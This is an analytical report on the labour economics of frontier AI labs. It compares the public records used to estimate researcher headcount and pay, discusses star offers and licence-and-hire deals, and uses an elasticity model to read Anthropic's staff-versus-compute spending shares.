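Frontier labs rarely publish figures on their research staff, so outsiders rely mostly on records created for other purposes, such as raising money, sponsoring visas or advertising jobs. The main records differ in what they measure, how late they become available and which researchers they leave out.

| Source | What it measures | Usual delay | What is missing |
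|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Total staff and staff costs | Weeks after each quarter, but only once a company lists | The split between research and other staff |
| UK company accounts | Costs of a British subsidiary | Up to nine months after the financial year | Staff of sister companies and staff abroad |
| US visa filings | Base pay for posts open to foreign staff | About a quarter | Most staff; all equity and bonuses |
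| Published salary ranges | Base pay in advertised jobs | None | Equity; people whom labs approach directly |
| Archived job boards | When advertisements appear and disappear | About a day | How many people each advertisement is meant to recruit |
| Professional profiles | Arrivals, departures and length of service | Weeks or months | People who don't keep a profile up to date |
| Pay sites | Total pay, as staff report it | Months | Staff who don't report |
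| Tender offers | Share price and the amount staff sell | Irregular | Staff without vested shares |
| Press leaks | Offers to well-known people | Days | Nearly everyone else |

### Company accounts

Employee-cost totals in securities filings are more reliable than most press reports because companies face legal penalties for false figures. It is hard to infer researchers' pay from them, though. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives a cost of $107,000 per worker a month, or $321,000 for the quarter. Dividing the $1.7 billion bill by $321,000 gives about 5,300 people, which matches the company's entire staff in September 2026. The average therefore covers all employees, and hiring many salespeople could lower it even if every researcher got a raise.

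Google and Meta publish accounts every quarter, but their labs are a small part of each company. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, according to Traders Union's *Meta salary data show premium pay for AI and engineering roles*. If 3,000 of them were AI researchers and Meta dismissed a third of those, its headcount would fall by only 1.3 per cent. Cuts or hiring elsewhere could easily hide the change.

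Google DeepMind's British subsidiary files separate accounts, but they contain little about staff. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows that administrative expenses fell by 20 per cent, from £1,391 million to £1,114 million. The directors attribute the fall to lower recharges, which are the amounts billed by the other Alphabet companies that employ the whole workforce. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the recharges for staff at £1.01 billion and notes that the accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no average headcount. The lower recharges could therefore reflect fewer people, lower pay or a new way of dividing costs within the group.

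Google's main British company publishes its headcount, which fell from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024, according to City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn*. But that figure doesn't show the lab's staff separately. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Google has also moved some AI leaders from London to California, so the number of British research staff could shrink while the lab as a whole grows.

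OpenAI's British accounts are more useful. The subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and recorded £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share-based pay, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). With pensions and other benefits, the total was about £2.3 million per employee. That average includes sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, so it doesn't show what researchers earn, as Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) points out. Staff also did not receive all of this as money, because the share-based part is an accounting expense for shares they can't freely sell, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026).

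The press reported these figures in October 2026, when the hiring decisions they describe were at least nine months old. UK private companies have nine months to file their accounts after their financial year ends. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, for example, gives 30 September 2025 as the deadline for DeepMind's 2024 accounts.

### Visa filings

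Before sponsoring someone for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, an American employer must file an application with the Department of Labor that gives the job title and wage. The employer has to pay at least the prevailing wage for that occupation and area, as Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* explains.

The best-known figure from these filings is a base salary of $1.38 million at Anthropic. It comes from Business Insider's analysis, repeated in Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore, filings show*, of about 80 roles that the department certified in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to March 2026). Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC — Visa Sponsorship* lists $690,000 as the highest salary for a research engineer in the company's 2025 filings. The two figures are not enough to conclude that top pay doubled in a year, because each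 may depend on a single post, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the $1.38 million post was for a researcher or an executive. The 2026 filings also include base pay as low as $133,952 under the same job title as that post.

Visa filings also leave out equity and bonuses, so they understate pay most for the researchers labs compete for hardest. Traders Union lists base salaries of $163,800 to $328,000 for Meta's AI research scientists and cites reports of total packages above $100 million for top researchers. A visa filing might therefore show little difference between one of those top researchers and any other scientist.

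Websites that compile the filings can also get different results from them. A filing may give a range instead of a single salary. H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $138,445* lists a range of $138,445 to $500,000 and uses the bottom, which is also the prevailing wage, as its headline figure. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* gives an average of $167,033 for 2026, while Ellis gives a median of $280,000 for 2025. America by Numbers may be averaging the bottoms of the ranges, which would make pay seem much lower than it is.

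Counting filings is no easier. Ellis lists 156 applications from Anthropic in 2025 but 223 positions for technical staff alone, plus 63 for research engineers and 62 each for recruiters, finance staff and data scientists. The similar numbers for unrelated jobs suggest the company requested places in bulk before it knew whom it would hire. Two more filings for research engineers, one for an Australian visa and one for a Chilean visa, have the same pay range, submission date and start date, so they also look more like reserved places than attempts to recruit two particular people.

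Approved visas give a better count of actual people. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Even if all of them still worked there, they would be about 4 per cent of its staff.

Immigration policy can also affect the number of filings. According to Business Today (2026), certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, but fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to a $100,000 visa fee, which mattered far more to companies that sponsor thousands of workers than to labs that wanted a few hundred. A judge has since struck down the fee. The fall at Google is therefore poor evidence that its lab froze hiring.

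### One job title for different kinds of work

Anthropic's research and engineering hires all have the title "Member of Technical Staff", according to Anthropic's *Join the team*. If a lab with this practice hired 100 researchers and 100 product engineers one year, then 20 researchers and 180 product engineers the next, it would report 200 new members of technical staff both times. Outsiders could not see the drop in researcher hiring, which is the change most relevant to automation.

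The occupation codes in visa filings don't reliably separate research from product work. Anthropic's filings classify one research engineer as a software tester and another as a research scientist. OpenAI's filings are clearer because they add a speciality to the title. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* counts 411 positions for software engineers in 2026, with median base pay of $255,000, and 188 for research scientists, with a median of $360,000. However, some of those software engineers may build tools for experiments while others work on ChatGPT, and the filings don't distinguish between them.

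### Job advertisements

Advertised salary ranges show what a lab will currently pay a new recruit in cash. Anthropic advertised one technical post at $405,000 to $485,000 a year plus equity, with no application deadline. If the lab raised that range, outsiders could see the change the same day. But equity could double without changing the range, and labs approach the most sought-after researchers directly rather than through advertisements.

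Advertisements also give a rough idea of how many people a lab wants. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which keeps a daily archive of company job boards, counted 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that an advertisement stays up that long because standards are high, the pay is too low or nobody accepts an offer. It might also be a standing invitation to apply, in which case OpenAI could have hired many people through it or none.

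The number of advertisements is therefore a poor measure of vacancies. A lab could stop hiring researchers and leave its standing advertisements up, or fill 20 places through one of them. The archive also doesn't show whether a company filled a job or withdrew it. A lab removing many long-running research advertisements within a few weeks would be more informative, especially if it kept advertising for other staff.

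### Professional profiles

Companies such as SignalFire, Revelio Labs and Zeki Data track careers using LinkedIn profiles and other public information. People in AI counted 778 research scientists joining Meta and 785 leaving in the twelve months to August 2026. According to 宁明亮, People in AI relied on what people wrote on LinkedIn and used keywords to identify researchers.

Meta recruited 778 scientists in a year, so it had not stopped hiring, despite the net loss of seven people. That loss is too small to trust, because Meta would have gained staff if People in AI had missed just 1 per cent of the arrivals. People in AI put annual departures at about 19 per cent of Meta's research scientists, which implies a total of roughly 4,100. The figures therefore probably include many people who don't work on Meta's most advanced models.

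Zeki Data's figures for Meta are quite different. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three people joined Meta in 2025 for each one who left. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, including engineers and research scientists but not managers, so the two sources cover different jobs and different months. Zeki may also undercount because it uses only public information.

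The sources also conflict over how many researchers leave Anthropic. Both suggest that its research staff grew by about 150 per cent a year, which would turn a staff of 100 into 250. According to People in AI, nearly three-quarters of the researchers had joined within the past year, so only about 63 of the original 100 would remain and 37 would have left. At Zeki's ratio of 22 arrivals to each departure, the same growth would involve only about seven departures. Profile data may therefore be good enough to show that a lab is growing quickly, but much less reliable on how many people leave. Changes of job title might explain part of the gap, since someone who starts calling themselves a researcher could look like a new recruit.

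Retention rates are also hard to compare between labs. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Fast growth by itself raises a lab's rate, because recent hires have had little time to leave.

### Pay sites, share sales and leaks

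Sites that collect pay reports from employees can include equity, which visa filings can't. In March 2026 Levels.fyi's *Anthropic Salaries* listed total pay ranging from $198,588 for trust-and-safety staff to $759,413 for software engineers. The top figure is below Epoch AI's rough estimate of $1 million for an ordinary researcher, so the site may have had few reports from researchers. Some sites are much less reliable. Salary.com's *Anthropic Salary* lists the company as having 50 to 100 employees and includes a review that praises its clean "retail environment".

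Staff who report their pay also have to estimate the value of their shares in a private company. According to Dagens PS, OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. An employee who valued their grant at the latest price would have reported about 70 per cent more equity, even though OpenAI had offered them nothing extra.

Tender offers provide an actual share price, which helps outsiders value new grants. But the amounts staff sell are a poor guide to current pay, because they mostly reflect past rises in the company's value. In October 2025, just over 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares, according to 宁明亮, or roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which accounted for about a third of the total.

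Press leaks are the fastest source. Gurman and Wagner (2025), citing unnamed people, reported Meta's signing of four OpenAI researchers one day after it happened. But leaks give less detail than slower sources, and reporters are more likely to hear about extraordinary offers than ordinary ones. The claim that Meta was offering $100 million bonuses came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which Meta was recruiting from. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a Meta executive told staff that some offers had reached $100 million in total pay, not as a signing bonus, while WIRED reported that this was the first year's pay in a longer deal. If $100 million was the total over four years, it came to $25 million a year, a quarter of the first-year figure WIRED reported.

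Counting leaks doesn't produce reliable totals either. Keenable, an automated search tool, found 68 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026 in one scan of press reports and 20 in another.

### What labs could hide or change

A lab could reduce its research staff without announcing it. At the departure rate that People in AI estimated for Meta, a lab with 4,100 research scientists would lose almost 800 in a year if it stopped replacing them. Its old job advertisements could stay up, and outsiders would have to detect the decline from profiles that many people update late. Labs can also use contractors, move staff between subsidiaries or pay for a team through a licence fee that never appears as wages.

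But many changes have ordinary causes. When Meta paused some hiring in August 2025, its spokesman Andy Stone called the pause a temporary measure for routine planning after a number of people had joined, according to TechYes. A company would probably say the same if it needed fewer researchers, so his statement is weak evidence either way. Meta's later hiring is much better evidence, and the 778 arrivals that People in AI recorded over the following year suggest that Meta did resume hiring researchers.

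### Disclosures that would settle most

Four figures from each lab, published every quarter, would remove much of this uncertainty.

- **Research headcount** would cover people who develop or train models, whatever their title, and exclude those who mainly work on products or sales.
- **Research hires by level** would give the number of junior, experienced and senior recruits, ideally with the number who left at each level.
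- **Research compute** would exclude the computing power that serves customers and separate experiments from AI agents doing research.
- **Agent hours** would measure how long AI agents spend on research tasks, along with the hours people spend directing and checking them.

Suppose a lab's research headcount stays at 1,000 for a year while its research compute triples and its AI agent hours rise tenfold. The flat headcount is then a sign of automation, because research is expanding without extra people. It would not be a sign if compute and agent hours had also stayed flat. A breakdown of headcount by seniority would show whether the lab had shifted from junior to senior staff.

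Headcount and research compute would probably help most, because auditors could check them against payrolls and data-centre records. Agent hours are harder to interpret, because they could fall as automation advanced. Ten copies of an agent each working for an hour would count as ten hours, but a better model might do the same work in one hour.

Labs have good reasons to keep these figures from rivals, especially the amount of compute they devote to research. Publishing them six months late would lose much of the warning time, because in the median case from Davidson's simulations, pay peaks only 6 to 16 months before AI can do all of the research. Labs could instead give current figures to a regulator or an independent auditor, who could publish a warning without revealing each lab's numbers.

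## Prices paid for AI researchers in offers and acqui-hires

Most of the best-known prices for AI researchers come from a few months in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their staff. Large technology companies also paid billions of dollars for teams at start-ups. These deals show what buyers would pay for particular people, but they cover only a small part of the labs' workforce.

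### The 2025 bidding war

Meta's Llama 4 model had a tepid reception in the spring of 2025 (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). By early June the company had reportedly offered dozens of top researchers packages worth seven to nine figures (Fortune, 2025), but one venture capitalist claimed to know of three people who had turned Meta down for OpenAI or Anthropic.

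On 12 June Meta announced its largest deal of the campaign, an investment in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would pay $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta with a small group of colleagues. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer when the company founded Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of the month. According to Axios, the announcement of the labs named eleven recruits besides Wang and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub.

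Meta approached more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least ten, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* It also hired Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, after Apple declined to make a counter-offer. Several staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, turned down Meta offers that WIRED put at $200 million to more than $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). One of them, co-founder Andrew Tulloch, joined Meta a few months later.

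Rivals responded in different ways. OpenAI gave staff more stock, let new recruits' awards vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Microsoft took more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI took over a dozen from Meta. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly told staff that he would not match Meta's offers because large raises for a few would be unfair to everyone else, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's new hires*.

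In August, Meta paused hiring in its AI division after adding more than 50 researchers and engineers, according to Slashdot's *Meta Freezes AI Hiring* (2025). Profile data from People in AI suggest the pause was temporary, and Tulloch joined Meta that autumn.

### Which figures are confirmed

Meta published the Scale investment but not its pay packages, and it disputed several of the figures that reporters obtained.

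| Recipient | Reported value | Original report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior OpenAI researchers | Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Meta called such figures false |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Unconfirmed |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | New York Times | Deitke confirmed an offer; the sum is unconfirmed |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal | Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

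Meta's denials don't rule out very large offers. According to 宁明亮, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann confirmed that Meta's offers were real and thought them fairly cheap for the value at stake. Deitke, a 24-year-old start-up founder, told GeekWire that Zuckerberg contacted him personally and that an offer soon followed, according to Benzinga.

The $1.5 billion figure is the hardest to interpret because it was the possible value with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price, according to the original report quoted by Boss Hunting. If the package had been all shares and the estimate assumed that their price would triple, the offer would have been worth $500 million on the day Meta made it. Nobody outside the company knows what Tulloch accepted. He reportedly left in September 2026, after less than a year (Gizmodo, *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending,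 Reportedly Quits Meta*), so he may have received only a small part of the package.

A refused offer is still evidence of what a lab expects from a researcher, because it shows a price the lab was willing to pay. It is weaker evidence of how much a lab must pay to hire someone, because many researchers also care about whom they work with or what they work on. A person who refuses $200 million from one lab might accept far less from another.

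The timing of payments could indicate how long Meta expected to need its recruits, but the reported terms support different conclusions. WIRED's sources said that stock for the first year vested immediately, according to OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*. A lab might pay this way because it expected researchers to be useful for only a short time, or to replace the unvested shares that recruits gave up at their old employers. Other grants at Meta reportedly depended on performance and took longer than the usual four years to vest, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Those terms would make little sense if Meta expected to replace the recipients within two years.

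### Buying a team through a licence

Companies can also hire a whole team at once. In a simple acqui-hire, the buyer buys a start-up mainly for its staff. Since 2024, large technology companies have often used a licence-and-hire deal instead. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and the employees it wants most, then pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The start-up passes much of that fee to its investors and continues with its remaining staff.

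Microsoft made a deal of this kind with Inflection, a chatbot company, in March 2024, hiring its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its 70 or so staff. Microsoft reportedly paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to contest the hiring. Three months later, Amazon hired most of the team at Adept, which built AI agents. Google then hired the founders of Character.AI, another chatbot company, and in July 2025 the leaders of Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI had planned to buy.

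Dividing each reported payment by the approximate number of people who moved gives a rough price per person.

| Deal | Reported payment | People who moved | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Up to 70 | At least $9 million |
| Amazon and Adept | $330 million | About 65 | $5 million |
| Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | About 30 | $90 million |
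| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | About 40 | $60 million |

These averages are poor estimates of what the buyers thought each person was worth. The payments also covered technology and bought out investors, and they usually exclude the salaries and shares that the new employer paid afterwards. At Windsurf, investors reportedly received about half of the money, which would leave $30 million for each person who moved. If the two founders took half of the rest, the other 38 people would average about $16 million. The table is also poor evidence of a trend, because Google hired a much smaller part of each team than Microsoft or Amazon did.

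宁明亮 warns that these deals may leave ordinary employees who stay behind with worthless options, because the buyer never purchases the company's shares. Windsurf's remaining employees faced this prospect for a few days, until another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the business and gave them a share of the proceeds. This risk makes start-up equity less attractive to someone choosing between a start-up and a frontier lab.

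Scale is harder to price because Meta bought almost half of a working company. Most of Scale's staff, around 1,500 people, stayed where they were, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). A source told RTÉ that Meta invested mainly to get Wang. If so, the price of him and his colleagues could be whatever Meta paid above the stake's ordinary value. Investors had valued Scale at about $13.8 billion in 2024, which would make a 49 per cent stake worth $6.8 billion and the excess $7.5 billion. But the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and if the company was worth that much, the excess was zero. That range is too wide to give a useful price for Wang.

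A company that pays to acquire researchers may not keep them. Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture behind modern language models, through the Character.AI deal in August 2024. He had left again by the summer of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

Competition authorities noticed that licence-and-hire deals could have the same effect as takeovers. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but could not investigate it after several member states withdrew their requests. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection did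 too little business in the country.

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission reportedly looked into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Department of Justice looked into Character.AI. None of these inquiries had led to a lawsuit by the summer of 2025, when Meta and Google made their deals with Scale and Windsurf. Meta bought non-voting shares in Scale, which American law lets companies do without notifying regulators first. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* points out that Meta had a particular reason to avoid an ordinary takeover, since the Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing it over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

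Regulation therefore affects these prices too. A company might pay extra for a licence it hardly needs so that it can get a team without a long review. The extra payment would look like a higher price for researchers, even though the company made it to avoid delay.

### Moves and salaries in 2026

Senior researchers kept changing employers in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June. 凤凰网 reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in July, citing exhaustion, and was reported within two days to be joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement. If the reports are right, OpenAI was recruiting a senior researcher to help automate AI research.

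Anthropic attracted these people after refusing to join Meta's bidding, but it may still have paid a lot for them. Shares in a private company whose value is rising fast can be worth more to a recruit than a much larger package at Meta, and outsiders rarely learn how many shares a recruit gets.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that by August Amodei was worried that some people were joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, according to one person familiar with internal discussions, and that interviewers asked candidates a blunt question about money. In December, after Anthropic's stock-market listing had made hundreds of its staff millionaires, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had rejected. If money is drawing in more people than Anthropic wants, fear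 of automation can't be keeping many away. That is some evidence against a large obsolescence rent, at least at a lab whose shares have done so well.

Advertised salaries are better evidence of what ordinary recruits are offered. An Anthropic advertisement from January 2026 offered $500,000 to $850,000 a year before equity. In August the company offered $350,000 to $850,000 for a research engineer, according to Accel's listing *Research Engineer, Discovery*. Both ranges start above the $300,000 median that Fast AI Jobs' *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) gives for 89 advertised research engineer salaries.

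Pay also seems to have risen for less specialised research posts. In January Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for a safety research job. By April, what appears to be the same job had a range of $350,000 to $500,000, according to Accel's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The minimum rose by 11 per cent and the maximum by 47 per cent. The wider range could instead mean that Anthropic had started using one advertisement for several levels of seniority.

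Anthropic also pays high salaries outside research. Mint's *Anthropic is offering up to $400,000 for a new role that requires 'significant travel'* describes a job organising events, with a higher maximum salary than the safety researcher's job had in January. AI can't have raised the event organiser's pay by making experiments more productive. Anthropic's rapid growth and the cost of hiring in San Francisco are more likely reasons, and they would raise researchers' pay as well.

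One of Anthropic's recruiting programmes fits the idea of AI as a complement more directly. Anthropic (2026) opened a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers that lasts six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. The company says that as models improve, research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. One would expect this kind of hiring during partial automation, because experience from other fields should become more useful to a lab if AI takes over much of the technical work. The short contracts would also suit a lab that was unsure how long it would need people, but they could equally well be a trial period.

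In China, pay has risen at every level. Starting pay for an ordinary researcher who trains models rose from more than 1 million yuan a year to more than 2 million (about $280,000) in one year, according to an employee quoted by Wallstreetcn. Doctoral interns in the most important areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while the average doctoral intern two years earlier earned about 10,000 yuan a month. This comparison exaggerates the increase because it sets the best-paid interns against an average, but it is still hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for beginners.

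Wallstreetcn reports that a few people at each Chinese company earn more than 100 million yuan a year, whereas ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Recruiters told ChinaTechNews' source that fewer companies were training their own foundation models from scratch. The number of employers for this work may therefore be shrinking, even as those that remain pay more.

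### Whether stars and ordinary researchers have diverged

The pay gap between stars and ordinary researchers is very large. Research scientists at Meta earned a median of about $400,000 in 2025, according to Lutz. A package of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year, nearly 190 times as much. In 2017, top pay for AI staff was around $500,000, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and DeepMind's staff costs in the mid-2010s averaged about $345,000 per employee. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but no plausible correction would remove such a large change.

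Ordinary pay has also risen, but much less. A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* estimated that salaries in AI and machine learning had risen 35 to 45 per cent in two years, or about 16 to 20 per cent a year. Equity may have added much more at the fastest-growing labs. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI*. The most publicised figures apply to a tiny group. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world can build frontier systems at scale, according to Forbes Croatia's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake*, and Axios reported in 2025 that even Meta's offers to elite researchers were more typically in the tens of millions of dollars.

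The task models in which workers differ in ability predict a widening gap like this one, but they also predict that pay will eventually fall for people whose tasks AI has taken over. Researchers' pay shows little sign of such a fall. An obsolescence rent would probably have narrowed the pay ratio between the two groups, because an extra $800,000 a year for that risk, for example, would triple a salary of $400,000 but barely change one of $75 million.

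A race premium explains the star offers better than automation does, mainly because of their timing. Pay for the most sought-after people jumped within a few weeks of Meta deciding to catch up. AI's ability to do research didn't change nearly as suddenly that June, so automation alone doesn't explain the jump well. Meta's belief that superintelligence was within reach may well have made it willing to pay more, but that would be evidence of what its managers expected rather than of what its AI systems could do. 宁明亮 argues that the premium goes to whichever position is currently the tightest bottleneck. If the bottleneck moved, a researcher could lose most of the premium even though their ability hadn't changed.

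In August 2026, Anthropic advertised a research engineer job at up to $850,000 that called for skills such as performance optimisation and distributed systems. If coding agents had already made the ability to write difficult code common, labs should have been able to pay less for it. Either AI still couldn't do the hardest parts of that work well enough, or engineers had become more valuable for directing and checking the AI systems that did.

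## What company accounts show about spending on compute and staff

Company accounts cover compute spending and a lab's whole staff rather than a few sought-after recruits, so they provide direct evidence about the labour share. Outsiders had almost no audited figures of this kind for a stand-alone frontier lab until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company added third-quarter results a week later.

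### How spending shares respond to more compute

Suppose a lab gets its research at the lowest possible cost, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is a constant *σ*. Its spending on the two inputs then follows

*wL*/*rK* = *m* × (*L*/*K*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

The left-hand side is staff spending divided by compute spending, where *L* is the number of researchers, *w* their average pay, *K* the amount of research compute and *r* its price. The multiplier *m* reflects how heavily research with current technology relies on people rather than compute.

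Suppose a lab spends 25 cents on researchers for every dollar of research compute, so its labour share is 20 per cent. Over a few years, its compute per researcher grows tenfold. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio rises tenfold to $2.50 and the labour share reaches 71 per cent. Compute is now so plentiful that a shortage of researchers limits progress, and the lab bids up their pay. If *σ* is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio falls to about 8 cents and the labour share to 7 per cent. If *σ* is 1, the ratio and the labour share stay the same.

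Automation can also reduce the labour share without any growth in compute per researcher, because it lowers *m*. How to interpret a falling share depends on *σ*. If *σ* is below 1, growth in compute raises the share, so a fall suggests that technology is shifting work away from people. If *σ* is above 1, growth in compute would lower the share even if AI did no research.

### Two opposite estimates of the elasticity

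Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one lab in one year. They reasoned that if pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab should raise its compute per researcher by *σ* per cent. They therefore measured how closely compute per employee followed relative pay, after allowing for permanent differences between the labs.

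This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But the calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the lab's best model. Larger models need larger experiments, so a lab with ten times as much compute may not be able to run any more experiments at frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with frontier-scale experiments, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

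The estimate for raw compute stays above 1 and the estimate for frontier experiments stays below 1 even with the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, so sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, while frontier experiments became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its relative price fell, which is how they would treat a substitute for researchers. But the compute needed for a frontier experiment grew faster than the price of compute fell. If an experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute and compute costs a tenth as much, the experiment costs 100 times as much. Labs that spend a growing share on something whose relative price is rising are treating it as a complement.

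The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Their headcounts include operations and product staff. They took average pay at DeepMind, and at OpenAI for a few early years, from financial statements, and estimated the rest from job advertisements, pay sites and news reports. Their only figure for how labs divide their compute came from The Information, which reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

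That assumption weakens the estimate for frontier experiments most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of frontier experiments, so experiments per employee vary only with headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. Pay and compute may also have risen together because investors put more money into AI, or because more compute made each researcher more valuable. In either case, the joint rise would not show how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

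The elasticities in Davidson's takeoff model (0.67, between cognitive tasks) and the AI Futures Model (0.87, between compute and coding) lie between the two estimates, though they don't measure quite the same thing. Whitfill and Wu asked whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. They think it plausible if *σ* is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, explosive growth would require better algorithms to make further improvements easier to find, which they consider unlikely. Their results leave open whether growth in compute should raise or lower the labour share in a lab's accounts.

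### Anthropic's staff and compute bills

Anthropic's growth from 940 to 5,300 staff was fairly steady. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an increase of about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 staff a year earlier. Staff numbers therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year both before and after September 2025. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports even faster growth when the company was very small, from 85 to 300 people within one year. None of these figures suggests a company-wide hiring freeze.

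Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) gives quarterly staff costs. Comparing these with compute costs over matching periods requires calculations from the nine-month totals and revenue ratios in Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026).

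| Quarter | Staff costs | Compute and infrastructure | Staff costs per dollar of compute | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $0.49 billion | $2.05 billion | 24 cents | 19% |
| Q1 2026 | About $1.2 billion | About $3.4 billion | 36 cents | 27% |
| Q2 2026 | $1.86 billion | About $5.6 billion | 33 cents | 25% |
| Q3 2026 | $1.71 billion | $9.86 billion | 17 cents | 15% |

The share rose by about eight percentage points in half a year, then fell by twelve. Comparing the third quarter of 2025 with the second quarter of 2026 would suggest that people were becoming more important to Anthropic, while comparing the two third quarters would suggest the opposite.

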